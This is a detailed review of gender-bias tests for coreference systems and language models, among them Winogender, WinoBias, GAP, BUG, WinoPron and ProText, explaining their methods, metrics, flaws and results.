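A coreference question has a right answer, but nobody can say how close the vectors for "nurse" and "she" should be. In "The nurse thanked the driver because he had waited", "he" refers to the driver, and "she" would too. A paired-sentence test, like the one behind the "manager" result, changes only the gender of a pronoun, so any change in the answer is due to gender. Two teams published such tests in 2018. Most of the results below are for coreference systems of that time, which newer models have since outperformed.

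### The paramedic and the passenger

Rudinger and colleagues named their test sentences Winogender schemas, after Winograd schemas, older test sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people or things and readers need common sense to tell which.

One group of Winogender sentences begins "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though". If the sentence continues "she knew it was too late", "she" is the paramedic. If it continues "she was already dead", "she" is the passenger. Replacing "she" with "he" or "they" changes neither answer. A system that always chose the paramedic would be right for only one of the two endings, so it could not score above 50%.

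Rudinger and colleagues also wrote a version of each sentence with "someone" in place of the passenger. Each occupation has 12 sentences, which combine two endings, two descriptions of the other person and three pronouns. With 60 occupations, the total is 720 sentences.

Ten crowd workers answered a question about each sentence to check that it was clear. Of the 7,200 answers, 94.9% matched the intended ones, compared with 86.5% for a set of the older Winograd schemas. The majority answer was the intended one for 718 of the 720 sentences, and both exceptions contained "they". Ambiguous wording is therefore unlikely to explain why a system answers differently for "she" and "he".

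### Three systems of 2018

Rudinger and colleagues tested a rule-based, a statistical and a neural system. The rule-based system, from Stanford University, uses simple pronoun rules, which Lee and colleagues (2013) describe in *Deterministic Coreference Resolution Based on Entity-Centric, Precision-Ranked Rules*. It sorts the possible nouns, generally putting subjects first, and picks the first one that agrees with the pronoun in gender, number and a few other properties. It looks up the gender of nouns partly in a table that Bergsma and Lin compiled from web news. In that table, "president" is 94.1% masculine and 3.0% feminine. If the system treats such a noun as simply masculine, it cannot link "she" to the president, even where no other reading makes sense.

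Rudinger and colleagues illustrate the effect with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, saying "he's my son!" Many people fail to realise that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In a similar sentence, the Stanford system linked "his" and "their" to the surgeon, but not "her".

The statistical system learned from annotated text how much weight to give simple features, including combinations of an occupation and a pronoun. The neural system learned more complex combinations and started from word embeddings, which could add their own gender associations. Both systems also used Bergsma and Lin's table.

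| | Rule-based | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different answers for "she" and "he" | 68% | 28% | 13% |
| Male pronouns linked to the occupation | 72% | 71% | 87% |
| Female pronouns linked to the occupation | 29% | 63% | 80% |
| Neutral pronouns linked to the occupation | 1% | 50% | 36% |
| Correlation with women's share of employment | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Correlation with the female share of mentions in text | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

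A perfect system would never change its answer with the pronoun's gender, and it would link half of the pronouns of each kind to the occupation. The neural system changed its answer least often, in only 13% of pairs, but it often gave "she" and "he" the same answer because it linked more than 80% of male and female pronouns to the occupation. The systems often linked "they" to neither person, which Rudinger and colleagues attribute to "they" also being a plural pronoun.

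### Employment figures and counts from text

Rudinger and colleagues gave each occupation a score equal to the percentage of female pronouns that a system linked to it minus the percentage of male pronouns. The score can range from −100 to 100, and a perfect system would score 0 for every occupation. The researchers correlated the scores with employment figures and with Bergsma and Lin's table.

All six correlations are positive, so the systems more readily linked "she" to occupations where women are common. The rule-based system's preferences correlate much more strongly with the counts from text (0.87) than with the workforce figures (0.55). This suggests that the system picked up its preferences from the text, and reflects the workforce only as far as the text does.

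A rough calculation supports this. The table's figures correlate with employment at 0.67 and with the rule-based system's answers at 0.87. If the table were the only connection between employment and those answers, the two should correlate at about 0.67 × 0.87, or 0.58, which is close to the actual 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.31 for the statistical system, which matches the actual figure, and 0.23 for the neural system, which is below the actual 0.31.

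The neural system's word embeddings might account for the difference, but the test is too small to show it. With 60 occupations, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.52, so the neural system's two correlations, 0.35 and 0.31, are indistinguishable. Only the rule-based system gives strong evidence that text matters more than employment.

Rudinger and colleagues also separated what they call "gotcha" sentences, where the right answer goes against the employment figures. A sentence with "she" is a gotcha if "she" refers to the person in a mostly male occupation, or to the other person when the occupation is mostly female. The definition is reversed for "he". The table gives the percentage of right answers.

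| System | "She", ordinary | "She", gotcha | "He", ordinary | "He", gotcha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 38.3 | 10.0 | 51.7 | 37.5 |
| Statistical | 50.8 | 45.8 | 61.7 | 40.0 |
| Neural | 50.8 | 36.7 | 49.2 | 46.7 |

All three systems did worse on gotchas, but each percentage covers only 120 sentences, and the neural system's drop for "he" is a difference of just three sentences. Accuracy was also low overall. The best score was 61.7%, and choosing between the two people at random would give 50%. The systems could hardly use the meaning of a sentence, so the test mostly measured what they relied on instead.

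### Two occupations in one sentence

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), introduced another test, WinoBias, which has 3,160 sentences and covers 40 occupations. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation, one in a job held mostly by men and one in a job held mostly by women, according to US labour statistics. A sentence is pro-stereotypical if the pronoun's gender matches the majority gender of the occupation it refers to, and anti-stereotypical otherwise.

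Half of the sentences require knowledge of the world to resolve the pronoun, such as "The sheriff questioned the housekeeper as she needed to find the thief". Finding thieves is a sheriff's job, so "she" refers to the sheriff. The sentence is anti-stereotypical because sheriffs are stereotypically male. With "he", it would be pro-stereotypical.

In the remaining sentences, grammar is enough to identify who the pronoun refers to. In "The supervisor helped the writer and then asked her to return the favor", "her" must refer to the writer, because English would require "herself" if the supervisor were also the one being asked.

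Zhao and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of a system's links that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the correct links that the system found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a text contains 100 correct links, and a system makes 80 links, of which 60 are correct. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60, and its F1 is 0.9 / 1.35, or 0.67. Researchers usually multiply F1 by 100 and report it in points. F1 is useful here because a system may leave a pronoun unlinked, which lowers its recall without lowering its precision. For whole documents, where a person may be mentioned dozens of times, researchers can count correct links in several ways, and the standard score averages the F1 from three of them.

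The table gives the results on the half of WinoBias that the team used for development.

| System | Sentence type | Pro-stereotypical F1 | Anti-stereotypical F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | Knowledge | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| Neural | Grammar | 88.7 | 75.2 | 13.5 |
| Feature-based | Knowledge | 66.7 | 56.0 | 10.6 |
| Feature-based | Grammar | 73.0 | 57.4 | 15.7 |
| Rule-based | Knowledge | 76.7 | 37.5 | 39.2 |
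| Rule-based | Grammar | 50.5 | 29.2 | 21.3 |

The average of the six gaps is 21.1 points, the figure that Zhao and colleagues put in their summary. All six are statistically significant.

Zhao and colleagues expected systems to do well where grammar settles the answer, because grammar and meaning then both point to the right person. A system that can use this evidence can rely less on the pronoun's gender. The neural system's results fit this explanation, since its average F1 rose from 62.7 on the knowledge sentences to 82.0 on the grammar ones, and its gap halved.

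The other two systems give less support to the idea that clear grammar reduces the influence of gender. The rule-based system's gap also shrank on the grammar sentences, but its average F1 fell from 57.1 to 39.9, so the grammar can hardly have helped it. The feature-based system's gap was larger on the grammar sentences. This was also true in the other half of WinoBias, where its gap was 4.6 points on the knowledge sentences and 10.7 on the grammar sentences. Clear grammar reduces the influence of gender only in a system that uses grammar well.

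The labels "pro-stereotypical" and "anti-stereotypical" are also rather coarse. In the statistics behind WinoBias, women make up 52% of editors and 95% of secretaries. Linking "he" to either job counts as anti-stereotypical, although few people would be surprised by a male editor.

Winogender and WinoBias rank the types of system differently. The statistical system that Rudinger and colleagues tested on Winogender is the same as the feature-based system in WinoBias. It changed its answers twice as often as the neural system on Winogender, but had the smaller average gap on WinoBias. The two tests used different neural systems and different measures, so a bias ranking from one may not hold on the other.

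### Men and job titles in OntoNotes

To explain the gaps, Zhao and colleagues examined OntoNotes 5.0, an annotated corpus of news, magazines, broadcasts, conversations and web pages that developers used to train coreference systems. Over 80% of the people and other entities that the texts refer to with a gendered pronoun are male. Male mentions are more than twice as likely as female ones to contain a job title, judging by a list of more than 900 titles. Both patterns hold across the different kinds of text.

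Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) report in *Mind the GAP* that less than 25% of the more than 2,000 gendered pronouns in the test portion of the same corpus are feminine, and less than 20% in the training and development portions. This is not unusual for written English, since "he" outnumbers "she" by a similar margin in Wikipedia.

A study of gendered usage would report corpus findings like these. Zhao and colleagues offer them as a source of the systems' behaviour, and they do explain some of it. If men in the training text have job titles more often than women, a system could learn to link "he" to occupations in general. All three systems in the Winogender test did link male pronouns to the occupation more often than female pronouns.

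The WinoBias gap needs a more specific explanation. Both people in a WinoBias sentence have an occupation, so a general preference for men with jobs does not favour the sheriff over the housekeeper. The system must have some information that sheriffs are more often male than housekeepers are, and neither of the two OntoNotes findings contains it. OntoNotes also cannot explain the largest gap, which is the rule-based system's, because people wrote that system's rules by hand and it learned nothing from the corpus. That gap more likely comes from Bergsma and Lin's table. Retraining the other systems on altered text is a more direct test, which Zhao and colleagues also ran and a later section describes.

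### A small gap as evidence

Both teams warn that their test can show that a system is biased, but not that it is free of bias. A system might treat all 60 occupations fairly and still be biased on others, or make gendered assumptions that have nothing to do with work. A system can also pass without resolving pronouns well. If it always chose the first person mentioned, it would have no gender gap but would be wrong half the time.

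Researchers have not always heeded the warning. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Tail Wagging the Dog* that developers use Winogender to compare models for bias, although Rudinger and colleagues offered it as a diagnostic. Researchers still use Winogender and WinoBias on large language models, for example in *The Confidence Trap* (2026).

To see whether such comparisons are reliable, Selvam and colleagues reworded the Winogender sentences in ways that should not matter. They replaced words with synonyms, added adjectives, or inserted a clause such as "who just returned from the beach". They counted how often several newer systems gave different answers for "she" and "he". A coreference system built on the language model SpanBERT looked less biased than a small question-answering model on the original sentences, but more biased on sentences with an added clause describing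 the other person.

The pronoun is still the only difference within each pair, so the changed answers are due to gender in both versions. But whether the pronoun changes the answer depends on how evenly the other cues balance, and rewording shifts that balance. Selvam and colleagues add that a system may tend to link "she" to the nearest person, which would be scored as occupational bias. An adjective such as "cruel" may also have gender associations of its own, so adding it is easier to object to than using synonyms or mentioning the beach.

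### Test sentences and natural text

People seldom write sentences like those in Winogender and WinoBias, which have one pronoun, two people the reader doesn't know and no context. To measure how much this matters, Lior and Stanovsky (2023), in *Comparing Humans and Models on a Similar Scale*, gave the same sentences to crowd workers and two newer coreference systems. The workers saw each sentence for a quarter to three quarters of their usual reading time, then answered a question about a person's gender.

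On sentences from the two tests, the systems were about 13 percentage points more accurate in pro-stereotypical cases than in anti-stereotypical ones. The workers' gap was at most 1.2 points. On natural sentences, from sources such as Wikipedia, the systems' gap fell to about 2 points and the workers' gap rose to between 5 and 7 points.

Lior and Stanovsky suggest that people quickly learn to answer template sentences without relying on stereotypes. The systems' small gap on natural sentences is only partly encouraging, because they were right only about 60% of the time there, compared with 76% or more for the workers. Still, the artificial sentences alone would have suggested that systems rely on stereotypes far more than hurried readers do, whereas the natural sentences suggest that they rely on them less.

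Zhao and colleagues had already tested natural text in 2018 by swapping the gendered words in the development portion of OntoNotes, so that "she" became "he" and "mother" became "father". They first replaced names with codes such as "E1", because a name such as "John" would have revealed the original gender. The neural system's F1 fell from 66.4 on the original text to 65.9 on the swapped text, a drop they did not consider significant. The feature-based system's F1 fell from 61.3 to 60.3.

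They conclude that systems often ignore gender when they have enough other evidence, and that WinoBias shows how they behave without it. The rule-based system was not part of this check, but its design shows how context can help, because it combines information from all the expressions it has already linked to the same person. A lone test sentence includes no name, but if an article introduces the president as Mary Smith, the system can combine the masculine entry for "president" with a feminine one for the name, and "she" then agrees with the combination.

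The losses may also be small because the F1 for OntoNotes covers every kind of reference, including references to companies and places. If one link in forty resembled those in WinoBias, and swapping lowered the score on these links by 20 points, the overall score would fall by about 0.5, which is what the neural system lost. The check is good evidence that gender has little effect on overall performance, but the effect could still be large on the few sentences that mention a female sheriff or a male nurse.

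Zhao and colleagues describe the losses as a lower bound on the bias because the swapping procedure makes mistakes. This seems backwards, since mistakes in the swapped text would normally make it harder to process and so exaggerate the loss.

### An audit of the sentences

Blodgett, who led the 2020 survey of bias research, later worked with Lopez and other colleagues to audit Winogender, WinoBias and two collections of sentence pairs for testing language models (*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, 2021). They asked what each collection was supposed to measure and whether its sentences measured it. Four of the researchers drew up a list of faults, then checked for them in all 120 Winogender templates and in samples of 100 pairs from the other sets.

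A review found no faults in 58% of the Winogender templates, 38% of the WinoBias pairs that rely on grammar and 22% of those that rely on knowledge. In the collections for language models, it found only 0% to 6% of the items free of faults.

Some faults are slips of grammar, such as "ask him" where the sentence needs "asked him", but others affect the answer. In one WinoBias sentence, a supervisor berates an accountant "for his poor behavior", and the answer key links "his" to the supervisor, although people are normally berated for their own behaviour. In another, a labourer persuades a clerk to give up "because he was stronger", with "she" replacing "he" in the other version. A system that links "he" but not "she" to the labourer may be relying on a stereotype about strength instead of one about labourers.

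These percentages depend a good deal on who is judging. An editor who reviewed the same samples marked only seven faults in all of Winogender, so at least 94% of its templates would be sound. Blodgett and colleagues regard the editor's counts as lower bounds. Both assessments favour Winogender over WinoBias. The editor found 28 unnatural pairs in a WinoBias sample of about 100, compared with one in Winogender.

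The faults weaken the 2018 results but do not overturn them. A grammatical slip that occurs in both versions of a pair cannot by itself make a system treat "she" and "he" differently, although it may make the sentence harder and so make the system rely more on gender. Wrong answer keys affect the WinoBias gap, which is a difference in correctness, but not the Winogender figures of 68%, 28% and 13%, which measure only how often the answer changed.

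Opinions of Winogender still differ. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls it "an exceptionally clean test bed" because its pronouns are balanced and its answers come from the templates, not from annotators who could introduce a gender skew. But balanced pronouns do not correct faults in the templates, and Gautam and colleagues found enough faults to write a replacement.

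Blodgett and colleagues also question the tests' reliance on American employment figures, because developers use the tests on systems trained on English from around the world. If women hold most of the jobs in an occupation in one country but few in another, the same sentence is pro-stereotypical in one and anti-stereotypical in the other.

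## Coreference tests on natural text, other pronouns and language models

Winogender and WinoBias were designed to test programs that only resolve coreference, using invented sentences and a few pronouns. Researchers have since tested systems on sentences from existing text, added pronouns such as "xe", and adapted the tests to language models, which have no separate coreference component. These newer tests are closer to real use, but the gender gaps they find are harder to interpret.

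### Two names and a pronoun

GAP, which Webster and colleagues built at Google, consists of Wikipedia passages with two names of the same gender and a pronoun that could refer to either. In one, a curler called Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's team and moves back to the city "where she had spent her junior days". "She" refers to Fujisawa, but both names belong to women, so the pronoun's gender doesn't help a system choose. GAP therefore tests whether systems resolve women's pronouns as accurately as men's, and it doesn't test for stereotypes about occupations.

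A program searched Wikipedia for passages with the pronoun before, between or after the two names. It found nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one, so the team oversampled the feminine ones. Three people labelled each of 8,604 passages, and all three agreed on 73%. After the team removed unclear cases and rebalanced the rest, 4,454 passages remained, half of them with feminine pronouns. Each passage has two names, so there are 8,908 pronoun-name pairs.

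The bias score is the F1 for feminine pronouns divided by the F1 for masculine ones, so 1 means equal performance. The table also gives the ratio for links between pronouns and names in OntoNotes, the training corpus of the three learned systems.

| System | Masculine F1, GAP | Feminine F1, GAP | Ratio, GAP | Ratio, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, 2013 | 55.4 | 45.5 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
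| Learned, 2015 | 58.5 | 51.3 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Learned, 2016 | 68.4 | 59.9 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Learned, 2017 | 67.2 | 62.2 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

All four systems did worse on feminine pronouns than on masculine ones in GAP. In OntoNotes, the rule-based system did better on feminine pronouns, and the 2017 system, which had the smallest gender difference in GAP, had the largest. The difference evidently depends on the text as well as the system. The OntoNotes ratios are also not very reliable, because the feminine pairs come from only 104 groups of linked mentions.

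### Why random guessing looks biased

A program that picks a name at random got a bias score of 0.90 on GAP, even though it cannot be biased. *The Gap on GAP* (Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz, 2020) attributed this to differences between the feminine and masculine passages. After marking every personal name in the test portion, the researchers found an average of 6.30 names in feminine passages and 5.55 in masculine ones. The correct name was also further from the pronoun in feminine passages, at an average of 2.32 places compared with 1.86. When the score was calculated with accuracy instead of F1, random guessing scored 0.849 and always choosing the nearest name scored 0.776.

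The subject matter may explain the difference, though neither team tested this. Webster and colleagues noticed that many feminine pronouns in Wikipedia refer to characters in film and television, and plot summaries tend to contain many names.

Kocijan and colleagues corrected the score by weighting the passages. Suppose a system resolves 80% of short passages and 60% of passages with many names, regardless of gender. If 60% of the masculine passages are short but only 40% of the feminine ones are, its accuracy is 72% on masculine pronouns and 68% on feminine ones, a ratio of 0.94. If the passages are weighted so that each kind makes up half of the score for each gender, both accuracies become 70% and the ratio becomes 1. The actual weights jointly balance the number of names and the position of the correct one.

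With these weights, random guessing scored 1.000, but the scores of most of the 16 later systems that Kocijan and colleagues re-tested hardly changed. The larger version of SpanBERT, for example, went from 0.94 to 0.93. Crowded passages therefore explain little of the gap in those systems, although other differences between the masculine and feminine passages may remain.

By 2019 the gap had narrowed. *Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns Shared Task* (Attree, 2019) reports that the winning entry in a public competition on GAP had an F1 of 92.5, compared with 96.6 for people, and a ratio of 0.97. These figures are not comparable with those in the table above, because entrants could use the two labelled names, whereas the earlier systems had to find the names themselves.

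### Swapping genders in fiction

Weighting can only correct known imbalances. *Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) instead pairs each natural passage with a counterpart of the opposite gender, as the earlier paired-sentence test did. Its passages come from 1,575 books of fiction, because swapping the gender of a historical figure would contradict known facts.

Each original passage has two men's names and two women's names. Xie and colleagues made a second version by exchanging the names within each gender, then two more by swapping all the gendered words and names. In one passage Tom told Maria "to mind her own business", and in a swapped version Maria told Tom to mind his. Annotators checked that every version made sense and had the same answer, which left 1,002 sets of four versions.

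Changing a name can alter a system's answer even when the gender stays the same. The bias measure is therefore how often a system switches between right and wrong when a name is replaced with one of another gender, minus how often it switches when the new name has the same gender. For example, if the rates are 20% and 15%, the measure is 5 percentage points. It was significantly above zero for all four systems tested.

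Comparing average accuracy would have missed the gender bias in the system built on the larger version of BERT. It resolved 72.6% of masculine passages and 72.1% of feminine ones, a difference that was not significant. A system can favour men in one passage and women in the next, and the two errors cancel in the average. GAP's ratio can miss bias for the same reason.

### BUG as a test and as a corpus study

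BUG, a set of 108,419 sentences, is the main collection for studying occupational stereotypes in natural text. To build it, Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, wrote 14 grammatical patterns that usually tie an occupation to a pronoun, such as an officer who "distinguished himself". They searched Wikipedia, PubMed abstracts of medical papers, and research papers on Covid-19 for these patterns. They kept sentences with one of 183 occupations and used American census figures to label each sentence as stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral.

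On about 1,700 sentences that people had checked, SpanBERT scored 10.2 points higher for masculine pronouns than for feminine ones, and 6.0 points higher for stereotypical sentences than for anti-stereotypical ones. Levy and colleagues contrast the 6.0-point gap with a 13.5-point gap on WinoBias, but the WinoBias figure comes from an older system and covers only sentences in which grammar can settle what the pronoun refers to.

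The 6.0 gap is also not a pure measure of stereotyping. BUG's sentences have no counterparts of the opposite gender, and most of their pronouns are masculine, so the stereotypical group probably contains a larger share of masculine pronouns. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the general advantage for masculine pronouns. The gap shrank when the occupation and pronoun were far apart, because SpanBERT did little better than chance on both kinds of sentence.

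BUG is partly a corpus study because its sentences come from a search of existing texts, and its counts describe how those texts refer to people at work.

| Source | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 63,677 | 16,368 | 20.4% |
| PubMed abstracts | 16,021 | 8,286 | 34.1% |
| Covid-19 research | 2,572 | 1,495 | 36.8% |
| All | 82,270 | 26,149 | 24.1% |

For a study of gendered usage, this is better than a plain count of "he" and "she" because each pronoun is paired with an occupation. But the count includes only sentences that match the patterns, and some of those may contain masculine generics.

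The errors are a more serious problem. People who checked a sample judged 85% of its sentences correct, which implies roughly 16,000 errors in the whole collection. In one published example, "Hiei's captain ordered her crew to abandon ship", "her" may well refer to the ship. In another, about a physician who "respects her autonomy", it refers to a patient. If most of the errors involve "her", the true feminine share is well below 24.1%.

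BUG contains nearly twice as many stereotypical sentences as anti-stereotypical ones, but much of that gap comes from the number of men in the corpus and is not evidence that writers follow stereotypes. Typically male occupations are about twice as common in BUG as typically female ones, and masculine pronouns are three times as common as feminine ones. If pronouns and occupations were paired at random, about 58% of the sentences would still be stereotypical (2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4). The actual share, leaving out neutral sentences, is 64%. This rough calculation suggests that the link between gender and particular occupations adds only a few percentage points.

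### "They", "xe" and texts about trans people

All of these collections sort people into two genders. Cao and Daumé found the same practice in the research they reviewed, including seven coreference papers from 2007 to 2011 that all treated gender as binary and did not account for newer pronouns.

Cao and Daumé assembled GICoref, a collection of texts by and about trans and non-binary people, including Wikipedia articles, LGBTQ publications and fan fiction. These texts contain cases that the paired tests leave out, such as a person who goes by "ze" or one whose name and pronouns change partway through an article. GICoref tests how well systems handle real writing of this kind, but a low score could also come from long documents or an unfamiliar style.

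WinoPron, by Gautam and colleagues, is a corrected and enlarged version of Winogender that isolates the pronoun by providing every sentence with "he", "she", "they" and "xe". In Winogender, 17% of the templates needed rewording for "they", because "he was" becomes "they were". Some of its paired sentences also differed before the pronoun, when they should have been identical up to that point.

Winogender also mixes grammatical cases. Of its 120 templates, 89 use the nominative ("he"), 27 the possessive ("his") and only four the accusative ("him"). WinoPron has 120 templates for each case, or 360 in total. With four pronouns per template, this gives 1,440 sentences. An independent annotator judged 98.2% of the templates to have a single, correct answer.

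Every system scored lower on WinoPron than on Winogender, by about ten points of F1 on average. The largest version of FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, fell from 97.5 to 88.8. It resolved 96.3% of nominative pronouns, 90.0% of possessive ones and 78.6% of accusative ones. Winogender contains few accusative pronouns, while WinoPron has equal numbers of each case. Weighting the three figures by each dataset's mix gives about 94% for Winogender and 88% for WinoPron, so the difference in mix could account for about six of the nearly nine points lost.

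Two recent systems trained specifically for coreference scored well on "he" and "she", close to chance on "they" and far below chance on "xe". The larger FLAN-T5 models handled all four pronouns about equally well. Gautam and colleagues suggest that FLAN-T5 learned coreference from written instructions, which may have helped it generalise to pronouns it had seldom seen.

### Telling bias from inability

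If a system links "her" to the wrong person, it may be following a stereotype, or it may be unable to resolve the sentence at all. Gautam and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two explanations, using WinoPron's paired endings, such as the customer's declined card and the cashier's finished shift from the start of the report. The method has four steps:

1. Keep the pairs in which the system links the pronoun to one of the two people. A system that leaves the pronoun unlinked has not attempted the task.
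2. Of these, keep the pairs that the system gets right in both endings with at least one pronoun, say "his". The system can then apparently understand this pair.
3. Look for another pronoun, say "her", with which it fails on the same pair. If it links "her" to the cashier in both endings, it has a positive bias between "her" and "cashier". If it links "her" to the customer both times, the bias is negative.
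4. Divide the number of biased pairs by the number that passed the first two steps.

If a system attempts 50 pairs with "her", can solve 40 of them with some pronoun, and shows a positive or negative bias in 10, its score is 10/40, or 25%.

Step 2 is a weak filter because success with one of the four pronouns is enough. A program that picked between the two people at random would get both endings right a quarter of the time with each pronoun. It would pass step 2 on 68% of the pairs and count as biased on about 42% of those. The method therefore needs a chance baseline or a stricter rule, such as requiring success with two pronouns.

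Gautam and colleagues applied the method to two sizes of SpanBERT, and both answered much more consistently than random guessing would. The smaller model was right with all four pronouns on 50.0% of the templates, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. It showed more bias than the larger one, and in both models negative bias was more common than positive.

Some results for the larger model fit familiar stereotypes, such as a negative bias between "secretary" and each of "he", "him" and "his". Many others form no pattern. The smaller model had a positive bias between "manager" and "them" but a negative one between "manager" and "their". In the larger model, no occupation had a bias for both "she" and the object "her". Gautam and colleagues conclude that each grammatical case has its own biases. The differences could also be noise, since each occupation has only one pair of sentences per case,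 and a result for a single occupation may change if the sentences are reworded.

### Language models and the probability of a pronoun

Researchers can test a language model by giving it a sentence and asking whom the pronoun refers to, as Gautam and colleagues did with FLAN-T5. Like other coreference tests, this is useful because each question has a right answer, but a model may fail because it cannot follow the instruction. WinoPron therefore includes simpler sentences with only one person to check whether the model can do the task at all.

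Other researchers compare the probabilities that a model gives to different pronouns. After "The developer argued with the designer and slapped", a model might give "him" a probability of 0.06 and "her" 0.02, making "him" three times as likely. Both continuations are possible, so neither is the single correct answer. The comparison shows which gender is more probable under the model, and it is more like the prediction scores for BERT than like coreference resolution.

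It fits Winogender especially badly. In "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she was already dead", the words that identify "she" come after the pronoun. A left-to-right model has not processed those words when it predicts the pronoun, so its probabilities are the same whether the rest of the sentence describes the paramedic or the passenger.

Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, report how far several models favour male pronouns on both sets of sentences.

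| Model | Male share, WinoBias | Male share, Winogender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Human annotators | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Every model favoured male pronouns, and did so more strongly than the annotators. The ranking of the models by male share is much less reliable. Of the four newer models, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest male share on WinoBias and the lowest on Winogender.

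### Calibration against a stereotype

*The Confidence Trap*, published in 2026, examines whether a model's confidence in a pronoun matches its accuracy. Annotators decided whether the version of each sentence with the male pronoun or the one with the female pronoun was more stereotyped. The study counts a model as right when it prefers the more stereotyped version, so accuracy here means agreement with a stereotype.

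The main measure is expected calibration error. It is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident on 60 sentences and right on 70% of them, and 60% confident on another 40 and right on 55% of those, the error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.14.

| Model | Error, WinoBias | Agreement, WinoBias | Error, Winogender | Agreement, Winogender |
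|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.157 | 0.686 | 0.086 | 0.685 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.193 | 0.662 | 0.099 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.429 | 0.509 | 0.373 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 | 0.630 | 0.136 | 0.657 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.154 | 0.684 | 0.112 | 0.696 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.240 | 0.648 | 0.131 | 0.679 |

Gemma-2-9B stands out on both sets. Its error was 0.067 on the WinoBias sentences that annotators had labelled male and 0.895 on those labelled female. A model that confidently chose "he" almost everywhere would produce this result. The other five models also had higher errors on the female sentences (0.50 to 0.61) than on the male ones (0.13 to 0.22).

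*The Confidence Trap* calls the models with low errors the fairest, which is hard to accept because the measure does not separate models that reproduce stereotypes from models with no gender preference. A model that had learned the annotators' stereotypes perfectly, and whose confidence in each was well calibrated, would have an error of zero. So would a model with no preference, if half the labels were male, because it would be 50% confident and right half the time. The measure can still detect overconfidence like Gemma-2's.

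### Small changes to the prompt

The wording of a test can change which pronouns a model tends to use. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested six open models with prompts about physical attributes, such as long hair or a moustache. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction. For example, one prompt asked for "the word that immediately comes to mind" and another for "the gendered pronoun".

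They measured the change as half the sum of the absolute differences between the pronouns' shares. If a model's shares for "he", "she" and "they" go from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the change is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/2, or 0.3. For most models the average change was about 0.5, so rewording moved about half the probability from one pronoun to another. Llama-3.1-8B changed much less. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction.

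Prompts that looked more like a bias test consistently made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Gao and Kreiss suggest that models have learned from their training text how to respond to such tests, and stress that a model need not be aware of being tested to do this. Their experiment cannot fully rule out the simpler explanation that the answers changed because asking for a gendered pronoun is a different question from asking for a word. It is odd, though, that asking for a *gendered* pronoun made "they" more likely.

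When Gao and Kreiss reworded the prompts of two published bias tests to make gender more prominent, the scores shifted considerably and sometimes reversed. They did not test WinoBias or Winogender. Scoring the tests by the pronoun a model chose also gave larger effects than comparing probabilities, because a small shift in probability can change the choice from "he" to "they". Researchers who compare models therefore need to use the same prompts and scoring for all of them, preferably with several wordings.

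### Misgendering in rewritten texts

Language models can introduce a gender when they summarise or rewrite text. For *ProText*, Kotek, Bowler and colleagues (2026) asked 100 English speakers to write 640 short messages and notes, each about someone identified by a name, job, title or family relationship. The texts refer to that person as "he", "she" or "they", or use no pronoun. The paper calls the texts long-form, but they average 66 words.

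In April 2025, Kotek and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each text as journalism and as humour. They counted errors of misgendering, which changes a stated gender, and gendering, which adds one the text never gave. Another language model identified the pronouns in the rewrites, and people checked its output.

When the original contained "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong in fewer than 5% of cases. When it contained "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender. For nouns with a clear stereotype, they followed it, using "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For nouns without one, such as "healthcare worker", they chose "he" more often than "she". In one text, where Mrs. Thompson goes by "they", GPT-4o kept the pronoun inside a quotation but changed it to "she" in its own sentences.

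The errors were most common with titles and family terms and least common with occupations. Kotek and colleagues suggest that developers have corrected the models mainly for occupations, which most bias tests measure. But the scoring rule may explain part of the difference, because many readers would infer "she" from "Mrs." if the text had no pronoun, and would not call that a mistake. Replacing a "they" that appears in the text is much clearer evidence of misgendering.

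The models also treated couples as consisting of a man and a woman. Given a text in which Eli Thompson had cooked dinner for "the husband", GPT-4o wrote "her husband". Gemini sometimes treated a singular "they" as plural, and referred to a new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, as "the Jacksons". A test limited to "he" and "she" would not detect these errors.

### Newer models and leaked test sentences

The newest models these studies tested, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-8B, date from around the beginning of 2025, and by 2026 far more capable ones had replaced them. The results therefore do not show whether current models still lean towards "he" on WinoBias or replace a stated "they".

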